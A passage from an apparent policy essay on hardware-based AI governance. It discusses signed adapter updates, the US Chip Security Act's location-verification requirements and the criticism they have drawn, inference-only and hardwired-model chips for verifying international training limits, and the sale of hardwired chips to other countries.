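A mostly fixed system with a small changeable part that accepts only signed updates seems most workable to me, both for rule-enforcing chips and for hardwired models. Its weak point is the signing key. If only the manufacturer can approve adapters for a hardwired model, anyone who steals the manufacturer's key or puts legal pressure on the company can change the behaviour of every chip that accepts new adapters. Requiring signatures from several independent organisations would reduce this risk but slow down urgent corrections.

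### The US Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring a much weaker kind of control. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

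Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows what the Act might require, although the final wording could differ. Within a year, exported chips would need a mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. The options include inspections, declarations by a trusted company, and location checks in which a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server.

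Huizenga's text does not direct the government to require a kill switch, any hardware change for location checks, or a device that stops chips from working outside a permitted area. It excludes chips that are not for data centres, so a hardwired model in a phone or speaker would be exempt. The text would help the government find a missing chip but would not limit what the owner could do with that chip.

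The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says staff at NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has since said it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips, which suggests that Foster is right.

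A more serious objection is that the tracking mechanism could become a security weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the same chips would run in American government and military systems, where an attacker might use the mechanism to find or disable them. If this happens, software checks are easier to fix than checks built into the circuit, but they are easier for a smuggler to tamper with.

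*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the March version as too slow and too easy to evade. Inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler could have time to move chips back before the inspector arrives. The basic requirement would take effect after a year instead of the 180 days in the 2025 bill, and stronger mechanisms might take about four years. Rehman has no legal background, but Huizenga's text has similar deadlines.

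### Inference-only chips and international agreements

If countries agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, they would need to check each other's data centres. The flexHEG proposals focus on programmable chips and appear to contain little about chips that can only run models, or only one model. Aarne and Petrie come close to this idea when they suggest separating chips for AI research from chips for running finished models. The chips for running models could have a permanent baseline ruleset that prevents their use in research. But the guarantee processor's rules would impose this restriction, so it would depend on a sound enclosure and a ruleset without mistakes. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be technically very challenging in early versions.

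An inference-only chip would have the same restriction built into its circuits. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power for inference and 20% for training, while secretly using all of it for one large training run. If inference-only chips supplied 80% of the computing power, this deception would be impossible, and inspectors could concentrate on the other chips.

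Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips were what the owner claimed, by examining the design and testing a sample. A single-model chip would be the easiest to test, because inspectors could give the same inputs to it and to a trusted copy and compare the answers. If the model could not be changed, the result would stay valid until someone replaced the chip. Inspectors would also have to check any adapter added to the model.

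Hardwired chips would be a problem if the agreement changed. If the countries later decided that a widely sold model was too dangerous to use, they could update the rules on flexHEG chips within months, but they would have to collect or destroy the chips with that model hardwired into them. An agreement that relied on hardwired chips would therefore need, from the start, a register of where they were.

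### Selling hardwired chips to another country

falkai suggests that a country could buy a million chips with a language model adapted to its own language and culture. The supplier could not cut off the service or read the country's data, and the country could not use the chips to run other models, such as one built for military purposes. Both governments might prefer this to a sale of GPUs or a subscription to a foreign online service.

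The buyer's independence would last only as long as the model was useful. falkai expects the chips to age quickly but to remain good enough for basic administration and health care. The country would have to go back to a supplier for a better model or to replace failed chips. It also couldn't retrain the model if it found a political bias in the weights. A country that already had enough GPUs would be more independent if it ran an open-weight model, which it could examine and change.

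The seller's assurance is limited because the chip restricts which model the buyer runs, not what the buyer uses it for. A hardwired language model can't guide a missile or train its successor, but it can summarise intelligence reports as easily as tax records.

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues instead for exporting programmable chips widely and using hardware checks to enforce limits on their use. The buyer could then switch to better models, and the seller would have more control over how the buyer used the chips. But if the chips needed regularly renewed licences, whoever issued the licences could also shut the chips down. A seller could also add expiring licences to hardwired chips, but the buyer would then lose the independence that made those chips attractive.
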